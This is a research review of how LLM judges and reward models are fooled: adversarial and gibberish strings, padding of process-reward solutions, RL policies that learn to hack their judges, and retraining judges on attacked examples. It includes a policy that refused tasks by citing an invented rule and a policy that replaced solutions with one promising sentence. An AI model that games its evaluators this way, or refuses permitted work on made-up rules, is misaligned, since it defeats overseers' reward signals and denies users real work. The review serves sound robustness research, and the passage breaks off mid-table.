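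The table shows average accuracy on three benchmarks (RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB), alongside accuracy on the easy and hard pairs of RM-Bench. In the hard pairs, the worse response has the more elaborate style.

| Judge | Type | Average | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch-and-Rethink 14B | RL-trained, reasoning | 84.2% | 92.0% | 77.6% |
| Branch-and-Rethink 8B | RL-trained, reasoning | 82.6% | 91.7% | 76.1% |
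| INF-ORM 70B | Scalar | 78.8% | 91.8% | 44.8% |
| SteerLM-RM 70B | Scalar | 66.5% | 48.3% | 54.3% |
| JudgeLRM 7B | RL-trained, reasoning | 64.3% | 73.2% | 54.8% |

Of the nine scalar reward models in the main comparison, INF-ORM had the highest average and SteerLM-RM the lowest. JudgeLRM's average was lower still, so reinforcement learning and reasoning together don't guarantee a good judge. But on the hard pairs, JudgeLRM was ten points more accurate than INF-ORM, which has a strong preference for elaborate answers that its high average doesn't show.

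Jiao and colleagues conclude from the earlier reasoning judges that reasoning needs a sufficiently large model. Size seems to matter within one model family, but training data and method evidently matter too. RM-R1 judges built on Qwen models averaged 73.9% with 7 billion parameters and 81.2% with 32 billion. However, the 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 was almost ten points better than JudgeLRM at the same size, and the 8-billion-parameter Branch-and-Rethink judge beat both RM-R1 models.

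The ablations vary the form of reasoning but do not remove it completely. Merging the two steps into one lowered the 14-billion-parameter judge's score by 0.9 points. Dropping the format penalty let judges skip some of their reasoning and lowered the score by the same amount. Accuracy also fell when the researchers trained versions with three or four steps instead of two.

All three benchmarks use ordinary responses with natural differences in accuracy, length and style. None adds a meaningless phrase or replaces a response with a colon. Branch-and-Rethink's results are therefore good evidence that a trained reasoning judge can avoid being swayed by an elaborate style, but the benchmarks don't test its resistance to adversarial phrases.

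### How large a training effect has to be

Going by the Qwen2.5 ablations, replacing the 72-billion-parameter judge with the 7-billion-parameter one and removing the question would cut the average false positive rate on the trivial-response test from 66.8% to 1.9% without any training. As a rough threshold, a smaller improvement than this is not good evidence that training helped if the trained judge differs from the prompted one in both size and prompt.

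Removing the question from the prompt reduced Qwen2.5-7B's errors about sevenfold, so when two judges share a base model but have different prompts, a difference of up to that size could come from the prompt alone. Multi-sub RM's 11-fold improvement over the same model is larger, but the comparison varies by dataset. On MATH, fine-tuning reduced errors more than 200-fold and removing the question reduced them less than fourfold, so a prompt effect of that size cannot explain the result. On NaturalReasoning, fine-tuning reduced errors threefold and removing the question reduced them almost sevenfold, so the prompt could account for the whole improvement.

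No single threshold can account for the effect of reasoning, which can hide a benefit of reinforcement learning or imitate one. If reinforcement learning turned Qwen2.5-7B into a reasoning judge with a false positive rate of 20%, the judge would look worse than the untrained model answering at once (12.6%), but its rate would be about half that of the untrained model with reasoning (40.4%). A Llama 3 8B judge trained in the same way could score 41.5% and appear to have nearly halved its errors through training, although prompting the untrained model to reason achieves the same result.

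Researchers can avoid these thresholds by testing the base model and the RL-trained judge with the same prompt, each with and without reasoning. They can then treat much smaller differences as evidence of an effect. With 1,000 questions and error rates near 12%, a difference of more than about three percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. The before-and-after test of decider-2b, which showed no measurable effect of reinforcement learning, held size and reasoning fixed in this way.

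## Attacks on scalar and process reward models

Reward models learn from human preferences or from labels for the individual steps of a solution, and they return a number instead of a written verdict. An attacker's search can follow every small rise in that number, as with the expected scores in Raina and colleagues' experiment. Many reward models are also free to download, so an attacker can use their gradients to find changes that would raise the score. Researchers have therefore attacked them harder than most of the judges discussed so far.

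### How step scores become one score

A process reward model gives each step of a solution a score between 0 and 1, based on the problem and the solution up to that point. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes how developers can produce the training labels without human annotators. A language model continues the solution from a given step several times, and the label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. If three of eight do, the label is 0.375. A cruder version gives the step a 1 if any continuation succeeds. Developers can also have people or a language model label each step as correct or incorrect.

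Whether a solution looks good or bad can depend on how its step scores are combined. If five steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8, the mean is 0.74, the product 0.12, the minimum 0.2 and the last score 0.8.

The best way to combine step scores depends on the training labels. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that the last score works best for models trained on continuations, because the estimate at the final step already reflects the whole solution. For models trained on labels from people or a language-model judge, the product and the minimum worked better. Process reward models that combine scores differently are therefore likely to differ in their training labels too.

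### Fixed edits to a solution

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested two families of process reward models for mathematics. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM estimates the chance of eventual success, so they used its last score. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM looks for the first error, so they used its lowest score.

They began with fixed edits to existing solutions. Rephrasing, lengthening, shortening or reordering the text changed the average score of either 7-billion-parameter model by at most 0.04, as it should. They also made edits that ought to lower the score:

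| Edit | Average change, Qwen 7B | Average change, Skywork 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption added to the reasoning | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Solution paired with an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Neither model's average score fell by more than about a third of the scale when the solution answered a different question, even though such a solution is worthless. Which model handled this case better is unclear. According to the paper's text, Skywork reliably penalised mismatched questions, typically by about 0.8, but this is hard to reconcile with its reported average of 0.20.

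### Tokens fitted to the model

Tiwari and colleagues next used gradients to search for strings of up to 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. Each string had to work on eight flawed solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME competition. The researchers then added it to eight from the 2025 competition. The strings were meant to be universal, like the phrases in the 2024 experiment, but most were far longer than four words.

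| Model | Tokens added | Average score, solutions used in the search | Average score, new solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 1 | 0.237 → 0.289 | 0.305 → 0.335 |
| Skywork 1.5B | 50 | 0.237 → 0.576 | 0.305 → 0.529 |
| Skywork 1.5B | 100 | 0.237 → 0.954 | 0.305 → 0.924 |
| Skywork 7B | 50 | 0.287 → 0.352 | 0.320 → 0.389 |
| Skywork 7B | 100 | 0.287 → 0.346 | 0.320 → 0.377 |
| Qwen 7B | 1 | 0.658 → 0.355 | 0.287 → 0.309 |
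| Qwen 7B | 100 | 0.658 → 0.437 | 0.287 → 0.245 |

The attack on Skywork 1.5B succeeded almost completely and carried over to new problems. This proves that at least one string makes the model give flawed solutions nearly full marks.

The other two results prove much less, because a failed search does not show that no such string exists. For Skywork 7B, 100 tokens did slightly worse than 50, although a longer string gives the search more tokens to choose. That suggests the search had not found the best string. Tiwari and colleagues also ran the search with a single random seed, and eight solutions are a small sample.

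These results also don't show which kind of evaluator is safer in use. Few real attackers have the access that this search needs, and Tiwari and colleagues did not attack a prompted judge in the same way. If someone attacks an open reward model through its gradients and a closed commercial judge with a list of phrases, the reward model may look weaker only because the attacker had more access to it.

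### Does taking the minimum protect Qwen's model?

Tiwari and colleagues suggest that Qwen's model resisted because its overall score is the lowest of its step scores. They argue that raising one step's score lowers others.

The minimum does give some protection, as Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, prove for added steps. If a solution has k steps with an average score of r, and an attacker appends m steps with an average score of u, then

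change in the mean = m / (k + m) × (u − r)

The mean rises whenever the new steps score better than the old ones on average. In the earlier example, appending five steps that each score 0.98 raises the mean from 0.74 to 0.86. The minimum stays at 0.2, because the weak step is still there.

Shihab and Afrin then tested Qwen's model with both methods. They took correct solutions, changed the final answer to a wrong one and tried 45 edits on each, such as adding steps that supposedly verify the answer. An edit succeeded if the wrong solution scored higher than the original correct one by any amount.

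| Problems | Successful edits, mean | Successful edits, minimum | Largest rise, mean | Largest rise, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 44 | 1 | 0.294 | Not reported |
| MATH-500 | 41 | 19 | 0.232 | 0.020 |

Most of the edits that raised the mean did so only slightly. On GSM8K, at least one edit worked on 16.8% of problems, but the rise exceeded 0.1 on only 3.7%. The padding did not need to be persuasive, since padding with no content also raised the mean in a control test. Edits that only corrupted the solution never raised it. Padding was also the main weakness of Qwen's model in *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026), where it raised the score by more than 10% on 47.6% of solutions without changing whether they were correct.

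Comparing the mean with the minimum holds the model and its labels fixed, so it is good evidence that the minimum limits the damage from padding. But the effect depends on the model. For a process reward model from the RLHFlow project, the largest rise was only 0.005 with either method.

This does not explain the result in *Reward Under Attack*, because Tiwari and colleagues placed the tokens differently for the two models. For Skywork, they put the tokens after the solution, where they could directly affect the last score, the only one that counted. For Qwen, they put the tokens between the question and the solution, because tokens at the end could not have raised the minimum. Each step's score depends on the text before it, so tokens in front of the solution can change every score, including the lowest. The proof for appended steps does not cover this case.

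Skywork 7B is also evidence against the explanation. It used the last score and had the tokens at the end, yet it resisted this search almost as well as Qwen's model, so taking the minimum score is not necessary for resistance.

Qwen's baseline makes its result even harder to interpret. The model gave the flawed 2024 solutions an average of 0.658, much higher than Skywork's scores, and inserting a single token nearly halved it. The interruption itself may have lowered the score, in which case the search first had to make up for that drop. On the 2025 solutions, which scored 0.287 before any insertion, the tokens made little difference. A direct test of the explanation would be to insert tokens at the same point in the same solutions, then search separately for strings that raise the minimum, the mean and the last score of Qwen's model.

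Using the minimum step score also has weaknesses. An attacker can rewrite the lowest-scoring step or replace the whole solution with one harmless, error-free sentence. A policy that Tiwari and colleagues trained against Qwen's model ended up writing such sentences instead of solutions.

### Polished answers with a hidden flaw

Scalar reward models trained on preferences score a whole response at once. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo et al., 2026) tested eight of them on RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 pairs, each with one sound response and one that has a specific flaw.

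For 784 of the pairs, two attorneys wrote or revised legal and policy questions and sound answers to them. A language model then rewrote each answer with one flaw, such as a fake authority or a missing step in the argument, while keeping its length and structure. Law students reviewed the results. The other 419 pairs come from LLMBar, the benchmark on which Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judges did worse than guessing.

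On the 967 pairs reserved for testing, the eight models preferred the sound response between 67.5% and 84.1% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and five of the models fell below that on at least one type of flaw. The worst result was from GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, which preferred the sound answer in 21.4% of pairs where the other answer had been stripped of appropriate caveats, although it chose the sound answer every time on one type of broken reasoning. Larger models were not consistently better. InternLM2-reward, with 20 billion parameters, averaged 79.9%, while a Skywork model with 3 billion averaged 82.8%.

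LLMBar allows a loose comparison with a prompted judge. In Huang and colleagues' test, GPT-4 chose correctly on 64% to 77% of LLMBar's adversarial pairs, depending on the set. RewardHackBench takes its off-topic responses from LLMBar, and on those the reward models ranged from 43% to 96%. The best reward models therefore seem to have done better than GPT-4, and the worst did worse. But GPT-4 is an old model, the two tests did not use exactly the same pairs, and neither test used meaningless phrases.

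### Gibberish that scores higher than a good answer

The pairwise preference loss does little to determine how a model scores text unlike its training data. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) showed that the resulting errors can be severe. They used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model whose words were scrambled into gibberish before the reward model scored them. The attacker needed access only to the reward model's scores, not its internals.

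One target, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark for reward models. It gave GPT-5's answers an average score of 17.5 and the gibberish an average of 33.6 or 43.8, depending on the scrambling method. With these two methods, 97.6% and 100% of the gibberish responses outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. For a Qwen-based reward model, the rates were 97.9% and 92.9%.

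Random gibberish beat GPT-5's answers at most 1% of the time, so the models do not simply reward anything unfamiliar. The search had to find particular patterns, and with one scrambling method the response also had to be long. Those responses averaged more than 30 points on the Llama-based model at the full 2,048 tokens, but only about 7 when cut to 1,792.

Such an attack is a threat mainly to automatic benchmarks whose reward model an outside author can query many times.

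### Phrases transferred to LMUnit

Li and colleagues tested much shorter strings, of two to seven tokens, on LMUnit, a 70-billion-parameter model that scores responses from 1 to 5. They found the strings using a prompted 3-billion-parameter Llama judge, then inserted them into responses that RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, lists as the worse of a pair. They report that the share of these responses scoring 4 or more rose from 37.7% to 80.9%, and the average score from 2.68 to 4.16.

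Li and colleagues got the 80.9% by averaging six success rates, one for the best string of each length, so it is not the success rate of a typical string. They also seem to have miscalculated those rates. They define each rate as a share of 100 responses, which would give whole percentages, but the rates include 74.1% and 64.5%. All six equal 20 divided by the number of strings tested at that length, such as 20/27 = 74.1% and 20/31 = 64.5%. The rates may therefore count strings instead of responses, in which case they are not comparable with the 37.7%. The rise in the average score still suggests that the strings had an effect, but the size of that effect is uncertain.

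LMUnit isn't a typical scalar reward model either. Saad-Falcon, Vivek and colleagues (2024) trained it on numerical ratings, preferences and written explanations. Like the FlanT5 judge in Raina and colleagues' experiment, it outputs an expected score. The result therefore supports the claim that adversarial strings can transfer between a yes-or-no judge and a scoring judge more strongly than the claim that preference training makes a model vulnerable.

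Both models in this test are based on Llama, and the most effective strings imitate Llama's chat markers, as they did against Omni-Judge. Li and colleagues did not test a prompted 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the same responses, so we cannot tell whether LMUnit's training made it more or less robust.

### Zero-shot judges as referees

A search found no published tests that used universal phrases to attack both a preference-trained reward model and a zero-shot judge. *EST-PRM* includes a prompted Llama 3 model as a baseline, but its reward models were trained on step labels rather than preferences, and instead of universal phrases it uses edits that leave correct solutions correct.

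The closest match is *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used reinforcement learning to find bad responses that three leading reward models overrated. People and two prompted judges then compared each bad response with an ordinary response to the same prompt. The table shows how often the reward model preferred the bad response while the people or prompted judge preferred the ordinary one.

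| Reward model attacked | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Each reward model had its own weakness. The Skywork model overrated responses that repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model overrated long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the larger Nemotron model overrated responses with no punctuation. The attacks transferred only weakly from the Skywork model and not at all between the two Nemotron models.

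The prompted judges usually recognised the bad responses that had fooled the reward models, but this doesn't show that they are more robust, because the search selected responses only for their effect on the reward models. A similar search against DeepSeek-R1 might have found responses that DeepSeek-R1 overrates and the reward models reject.

In the attack on the 70-billion-parameter model, Llama 405B also preferred the ordinary response far less often than people did. Inconsistency may explain some of this gap, since a judge's preference counted only if it was the same with the responses in both orders. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the attacks may have fooled the judges too.

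A fair test would run the same search for adversarial phrases against a reward model and a prompted judge built on the same base model, then try the phrases found against each evaluator on the other. If the reward model were weaker only against the phrases found by attacking it, the existing results would mostly reflect which evaluator the researchers chose to attack.

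## Training a policy against the judge

An evaluator can pass every test on a fixed list of adversarial phrases and still be exploited by a policy trained against it. The list contains only phrases that researchers thought to try or found on another model. During training, the policy tries responses on the evaluator in use and learns which ones score well. It may shorten its answers, pad them, change their tone or leave out the solution, and nobody has to guess in advance which of these will work.

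Researchers measured this effect on scalar reward models before language models became common judges. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained policies on learned reward models. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) recounts that a separate "gold" reward model replaced human annotators, and that its score for the policy rose and then fell during training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the fitted curve as gold score = d × (α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and α and β depend on the reward model's size and training data. The curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). If α is twice β, the peak is at about d = 2.7, and the gain is gone by d = 7.4. The curve also fits policies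 trained directly on preferences, with no separate reward model.

### A policy that stopped answering

The training run that led Zhao and colleagues to their ten trivial responses produced a policy that almost never answered the question. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with four responses to each, and used Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. A small penalty for moving away from the original model did not prevent the collapse. When given 5,000 new questions after training, the policy responded to 94.3% of them with only "Thought Process:" and to almost all the others with some other opening line. The judge marked about 90% of these responses correct.

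In the later fixed-phrase test, the same judge accepted "Solution" 82% of the time and "Thought process:" 79% of the time, averaged over the five datasets. Yet "Solution" on its own made up less than 1% of the policy's final responses. The two sets of questions differed, but the mismatch suggests that a judge's acceptance rates alone do not determine which phrase a policy converges on.

### Which phrase takes over

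Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, explain the outcome with a simple product, which they call a phrase's exposure:

exposure = responses per step × chance that the policy writes the phrase × chance that the judge accepts it

This is the expected number of rewards the phrase earns per training step at the start. With 256 responses per step, a phrase that the policy writes 2% of the time and the judge accepts 61% of the time earns about 3.1 rewards. A phrase that the judge accepts 90% of the time earns only about 0.9 if the policy writes it 0.4% of the time.

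The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy on mathematics problems against seven judges. The original policy wrote only 19 suspicious phrases in 174,760 responses, and runs that started from an unaltered policy showed no exploitation within 300 steps. In most runs, the researchers therefore first fine-tuned the policy to write 14 kinds of phrase at controlled rates. A phrase took over in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first phrase to take over had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only six.

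All 12 of these runs used hard problems, where an adversarial phrase is often the only response in its group that the judge accepts. GRPO then gives the phrase about 2.6 times the advantage it would get on an easy problem, where several honest answers also earn the reward.

Two of the judges bear directly on whether training in judging helps. R1-Distill-Verifier is a fine-tuned version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting policies against both:

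| | Base model | Fine-tuned judge |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary answers | 93.3% | 97.9% |
| Accepts a lone curly bracket | 13% | 63% |
| Accepts "Thought process:" | 37% | 61% |
| Hard-problem runs with exploitation | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Fine-tuning made this judge more accurate but also easier to exploit. Three runs per judge is a small sample, but the acceptance rates, measured on 471 problems, support the same conclusion. Fine-tuning had the opposite effect on Multi-sub RM, which accepted far fewer trivial responses than its base model. A specialised judge can also be hard to exploit. xVerify, which has only 0.5 billion parameters, accepted each of the 14 phrases on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it.

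### Two judges that fixed phrases misjudged

General-Verifier had an error rate under 4% on every dataset in the fixed-phrase test by Li and colleagues. But when they used it to reward a policy with 0.5 billion parameters, all five runs collapsed, which they define as the judge having accepted 200 wrong responses. In each run, it wrongly accepted about half of the 8,000 responses. Many of the policy's solutions broke off before reaching an answer, and General-Verifier made one up in its own reasoning and then accepted it.

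The collapse is less surprising given how badly General-Verifier did in Zhao and colleagues' test. It also fits the earlier explanation that Li and colleagues' fixed-phrase test missed mistakes the judge made after its first word.

Fine-tuning General-Verifier to judge gave no visible protection against collapse. Qwen3-30B, a prompted judge, led to collapse in five of ten comparable runs. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven between the two judges about 8% of the time, so the runs don't show that General-Verifier was worse, but they give no reason to think it was better.

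The opposite happened with Omni-Judge. Transferred strings fooled it on almost every mathematics question, but when Li and colleagues used it to reward the same small policy, the policy did not exploit it. Most of the strings that fool Omni-Judge imitate chat markers, which the policy never wrote, so their exposure, in Lyu and colleagues' terms, was zero. The result may not hold for other ways of reading the verdict, because in Zhao and colleagues' test Omni-Judge often accepted a blank space, which a policy can easily produce.

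The strength of the policy also matters. When Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against the prompted Qwen3-30B judge, three runs produced 96, 164 and 191 wrongly accepted responses, so none reached the threshold for collapse. The larger policy solved more problems and could earn more of its reward from correct answers.

### Process reward models under training

Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy on problems from the 2024 AIME competition, with a process reward model as the only source of reward. They report rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4% in the abstract, but the detailed results differ by reward model. With the smaller Skywork reward model, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. With Qwen's reward model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero.

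Qwen's model was the one that had resisted the search for adversarial tokens, but in that test the flawed solution had to stay in place. The policy dropped the solution and answered every problem with one sentence promising to solve it step by step.

The policy trained against Skywork's model kept writing solutions, so the researchers checked how much of its reward came from wording. On problems from the 2025 competition, training raised the average reward from 0.246 to 0.641. When the researchers rephrased the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics, the average fell to 0.472. Wording accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. Rephrasing ordinary solutions had lowered the larger Skywork model's average score by only 0.02, so a fixed test of that kind would probably not have revealed the problem.

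These policies had little chance of earning rewards by solving problems correctly, since an accuracy of 3–4% is about one of the 30 problems in a year's competition. Lyu and colleagues found that exploits spread in this situation, and a stronger policy might have relied on exploits less.

### Wrong answers that need no phrase

A policy can also exploit a judge without using any odd phrase. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small policies on arithmetic problems against prompted judges that did not see the reference answers. The table shows results for the smaller policy, which started with an accuracy of 33%. The last column is the share of the policy's wrong answers that the judge rated above a fixed threshold, set so that 80% of correct answers passed at the start.

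| Prompted judge | Policy's accuracy after 150 steps | Answers accepted, start → step 150 | Wrong answers above threshold, start → steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 9% | 68% → 100% | 45% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 25% | 57% → 91% | 27% → 86% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33% | 47% → 58% | 16% → 47% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 21% | 59% → 94% | 27% → 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30% | 60% → 88% | 28% → 76% |

The judges accepted more and more answers while accuracy stayed level or fell. Even rewarding only correct answers brought no clear improvement for this policy, so the evidence against the judges is the rise in accepted wrong answers, not the level accuracy. For the larger policy, rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, while no judge raised it by more than 4 points on average.

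The accepted answers were mostly fluent solutions with a mistake. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted one in which every step was right except the final addition. A judge that ignored every meaningless phrase could still accept such answers.

Across the 12 pairings of judge and policy, judges that were better at the start at rating correct answers above wrong ones were exploited less deeply, with a rank correlation of −0.69. R1-Distill-Verifier seems to contradict this, since it was both more accurate and easier to exploit than its base model. The type of exploit may explain the discrepancy. Skill at judging ordinary answers should help against a plausible wrong solution, but it helps little against a curly bracket if the judge never had to reject one in training.

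### Reasoning judges and direct-score judges

None of the judges discussed so far in this section is known to have been trained by reinforcement learning to give correct verdicts. The closest test of such judges comes from Liu and colleagues at Meta, who trained judges with the partial-credit reward described earlier, then trained policies against them.

The researchers used gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, as the single standard for both judges and policies. They prompted it to score responses from 0 to 9, which produced about 164,000 labelled examples. They then trained Qwen3 models of different sizes on these examples in two main ways. Direct-score judges were trained by supervised fine-tuning to output only the score. Reasoning judges were first trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and scores (distillation), and then trained with GRPO.

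Each judge supplied the reward for training policies built on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B for up to 1,200 steps. During training, a reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored the policies' responses to 1,000 held-out prompts. If a policy's scores rise under its own judge but fall under the reference judge, the policy is exploiting a weakness that the reference judge does not share.

The table compares the outcomes with how closely each judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b on ordinary responses, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, scaled so that 100 is perfect agreement.

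| Judge | Training | Agreement | Reference judge's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, direct score | Supervised | 87.8 | Rise, then fall |
| 14B, direct score, with rubrics | Supervised | 89.7 | Rise, then fall |
| 4B, reasoning | GRPO alone | 85.1 | Rise, then fall |
| 8B, reasoning | GRPO alone | 86.0 | Rise, then fall |
| 4B, reasoning | Distillation, then GRPO | 85.9 | Keep rising |
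| 8B, reasoning | Distillation, then GRPO | 89.3 | Keep rising |

Policies exploited the direct-score judges at every size. Most policies reached the maximum score of 9 from the judge they were trained against, while their scores from the reference judge fell. With larger judges, the reference scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell. For the 14-billion-parameter judge, the researchers also tried four strengths of penalty for moving away from the original policy, and none helped.

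Policies still exploited that judge when it had a rubric for each prompt, written by gpt-oss-120b. With these rubrics, it agreed with the reference judge slightly more closely than the best reasoning judge did. Agreement on ordinary responses was therefore a poor predictor of whether policies would exploit a judge in training.

Policies trained against the distilled 4B and 8B reasoning judges earned steadily higher scores from gpt-oss-120b, slowly at first and then much faster after 700 to 1,000 steps. But the researchers read about 100 responses from the Llama policy trained against the 4B judge and found the same trick in all of them. The policy refused the task, cited an invented rule against it and added a note praising the refusal.

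Without this reading, the rising scores would have counted as evidence that reasoning judges prevent exploitation. A shorter experiment would also have missed the trick, since a run of 500 steps would have ended before the scores jumped. With a batch size of 1,024, the policies had submitted at least 700,000 responses before the jump, far more attempts than any fixed-phrase test includes.

### The same outputs deceive prompted judges

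The outputs that fooled the trained judge also fooled two prompted judges. One was gpt-oss-120b itself, whose prompt already told it to give very low scores to responses crafted to get high ones. Even after the researchers rewrote the prompt to target this pattern, the model failed to detect it.

The other judge was GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. It is one of the standard judges for Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark in which a judge compares each model's response with one from a baseline model. In creative writing, the Llama policy won 89.6% of the time against Gemini 2.0 Flash, second only to o3 (92.4%) and just ahead of DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%). On the benchmark's hard prompts, which are mostly technical, it scored 39.1%. Policies built on the two Qwen models did worse on this benchmark, so the trick's success depends partly on the policy.

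Judging by comparison did not protect the judges either, although it was much safer in the experiments by Raina and colleagues. Liu and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter judges to choose between two responses. They then compared a policy's responses to the same prompt and rewarded each one by the share of the others it beat. The reference judge's rating of the policy trained against the direct judge again fell. The policy trained against the reasoning judge won 90.8% of comparisons in creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to o3 on both, again with deceptive outputs. The earlier experiment used four-word phrases, whereas a policy can rewrite the whole response.

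These results suggest that zero-shot judges and judges trained with reinforcement learning are about equally vulnerable, since the same outputs deceived both. The zero-shot judges were the larger models, and the policy had never trained against GPT-4.1. But GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and current frontier models may resist these outputs better. Subramanian found that they usually ignore a short note endorsing a response, though the outputs here are longer.

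### What reinforcement learning contributed

Reinforcement learning made malformed verdicts, such as endlessly repeated text, much rarer in the distilled judges, but had little other measurable effect. This reduction could matter for robustness, because a policy might learn to exploit malformed verdicts if they ever earned it a reward. However, Liu and colleagues report no policies trained against judges that had only been distilled, so their results can't show whether the GRPO stage made the judges harder or easier to deceive.

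The judges trained by GRPO alone most resemble J1 and other judges that learn mainly from rewards for correct verdicts. Policies exploited them much as they exploited the direct-score judges. At 4 billion parameters, the judge trained by GRPO alone agreed with the reference judge almost as often as the distilled one did (85.1 against 85.9), so the small difference in accuracy is unlikely to explain the different outcomes.

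Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the reference judge's reasoning is essential. The training objective may explain why. GRPO rewards a judge for reaching the right score by any reasoning, so the judge may end up with weaknesses that the reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, does not have. Distillation also trains the judge to reason like gpt-oss-120b, so it should share more of that model's weaknesses. A policy that exploits those shared weaknesses will look good to both judges. If so, distillation made the judge more like the reference judge but did not make it robust.

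Another possibility is that the distilled judges were harder to exploit, so only an unusually strong trick could work on them. Some evidence supports this. Liu and colleagues distilled three 8B judges from reasoning that averaged 43, 200 and 982 tokens. Policies reached high scores fastest against the judge that reasoned least, and exploited it more severely than the judge with medium-length reasoning. Even with 1.7B judges, exploitation was less severe when the judge reasoned, though the policies still got worse eventually. Longer reasoning may therefore delay exploitation, which would help a developer who stops training early.

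As a zero-shot control for the 4B judges, the researchers used the original Qwen3-4B, with reasoning but no training in judging, to reward the same kinds of policy. It soon gave the policies higher scores, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b showed only limited improvement. The untrained model was therefore a weak source of rewards, but this doesn't show that it is less robust than the trained versions, because the much higher scores that policies earned with the distilled version came at least partly from deceiving the reference judge. Ranking the three versions of Qwen3-4B would require people to grade the policies' responses.

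## Retraining judges on attacked examples

Most of the judges that policies exploited had no examples of the exploit in their training data. An obvious remedy is to collect such examples, label them as wrong and retrain the judge. Retraining also helps separate the effect of the examples from that of the training objective, because researchers can change the examples while keeping the base model and the objective fixed.

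### Master-RM

Zhao and colleagues started with the 160,000 examples used to train Multi-sub RM. They picked 20,000 at random and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, solve the questions step by step. They kept only the first sentence of each solution, which typically announces what the solver is about to do, and labelled it "no". They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all 180,000 examples with the standard cross-entropy loss and called the result Master-RM.

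The added sentences are the only known difference from Multi-sub RM, although that judge comes from an earlier project and some training settings may differ too.

| | Multi-sub RM | Master-RM (7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Average false positive rate, ten trivial responses | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| Highest rate, one response on one dataset | 11.5% | 2.9% |
| Average rate on NaturalReasoning | 5.2% | 0.7% |
| Agreement with human verdicts (kappa) | 0.91 | 0.90 |
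| Accuracy on VerifyBench | 95.0% | 94.5% |
| Accuracy on the harder VerifyBench | 82.5% | 84.4% |

The 20,000 sentences do not overlap with the ten trivial responses, so Master-RM had to generalise. It did so even for responses that look nothing like an English sentence. On NaturalReasoning, the false positive rate fell from 11.5% to 0.1% for a blank space and from 11.0% to 2.9% for a colon. The judge's agreement with people hardly changed, so it had not simply learned to answer "no" more often.

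Supervised training on suitable examples, without reinforcement learning, was enough to make a 7-billion-parameter judge far more resistant than any of the prompted models in the same test. Greater size did not help, as a 32-billion-parameter version trained on the same data had a higher average rate of 0.8%.

The improvement nearly disappears against the larger set of strings that Li and colleagues found by searching on other models. At least one of those strings fooled Multi-sub RM on an average of 6.2% of questions across four datasets, and Master-RM on 5.8%. These are any-of-K rates, so each individual string may still have become much weaker. Some of the remaining acceptances may be correct, because a judge should accept a string that contains the right answer, as most strings did in the search on Omni-Judge. Still, Master-RM's near-zero rate on ten phrases overstates its resistance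 to a wider search.

### Training on strings found by searching

Li and colleagues also used their strings to train three judges to resist attacks. For each judge they prepared 10,000 examples, half with correct answers and half with something the judge should reject: a wrong answer, a string on its own, or a string inside a plausible solution. They trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed.

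The training strings came only from searches on models in the judge's own family, and strings from other families were held out for testing. Common kinds of string dominated the training examples under "plain" sampling, while "balanced" sampling gave each of nine kinds an equal share. The table shows the share of questions on which at least one string worked.

| Judge | Hardening | Strings from its own family | Held-out strings |
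|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | None | 99.4% | 98.3% |
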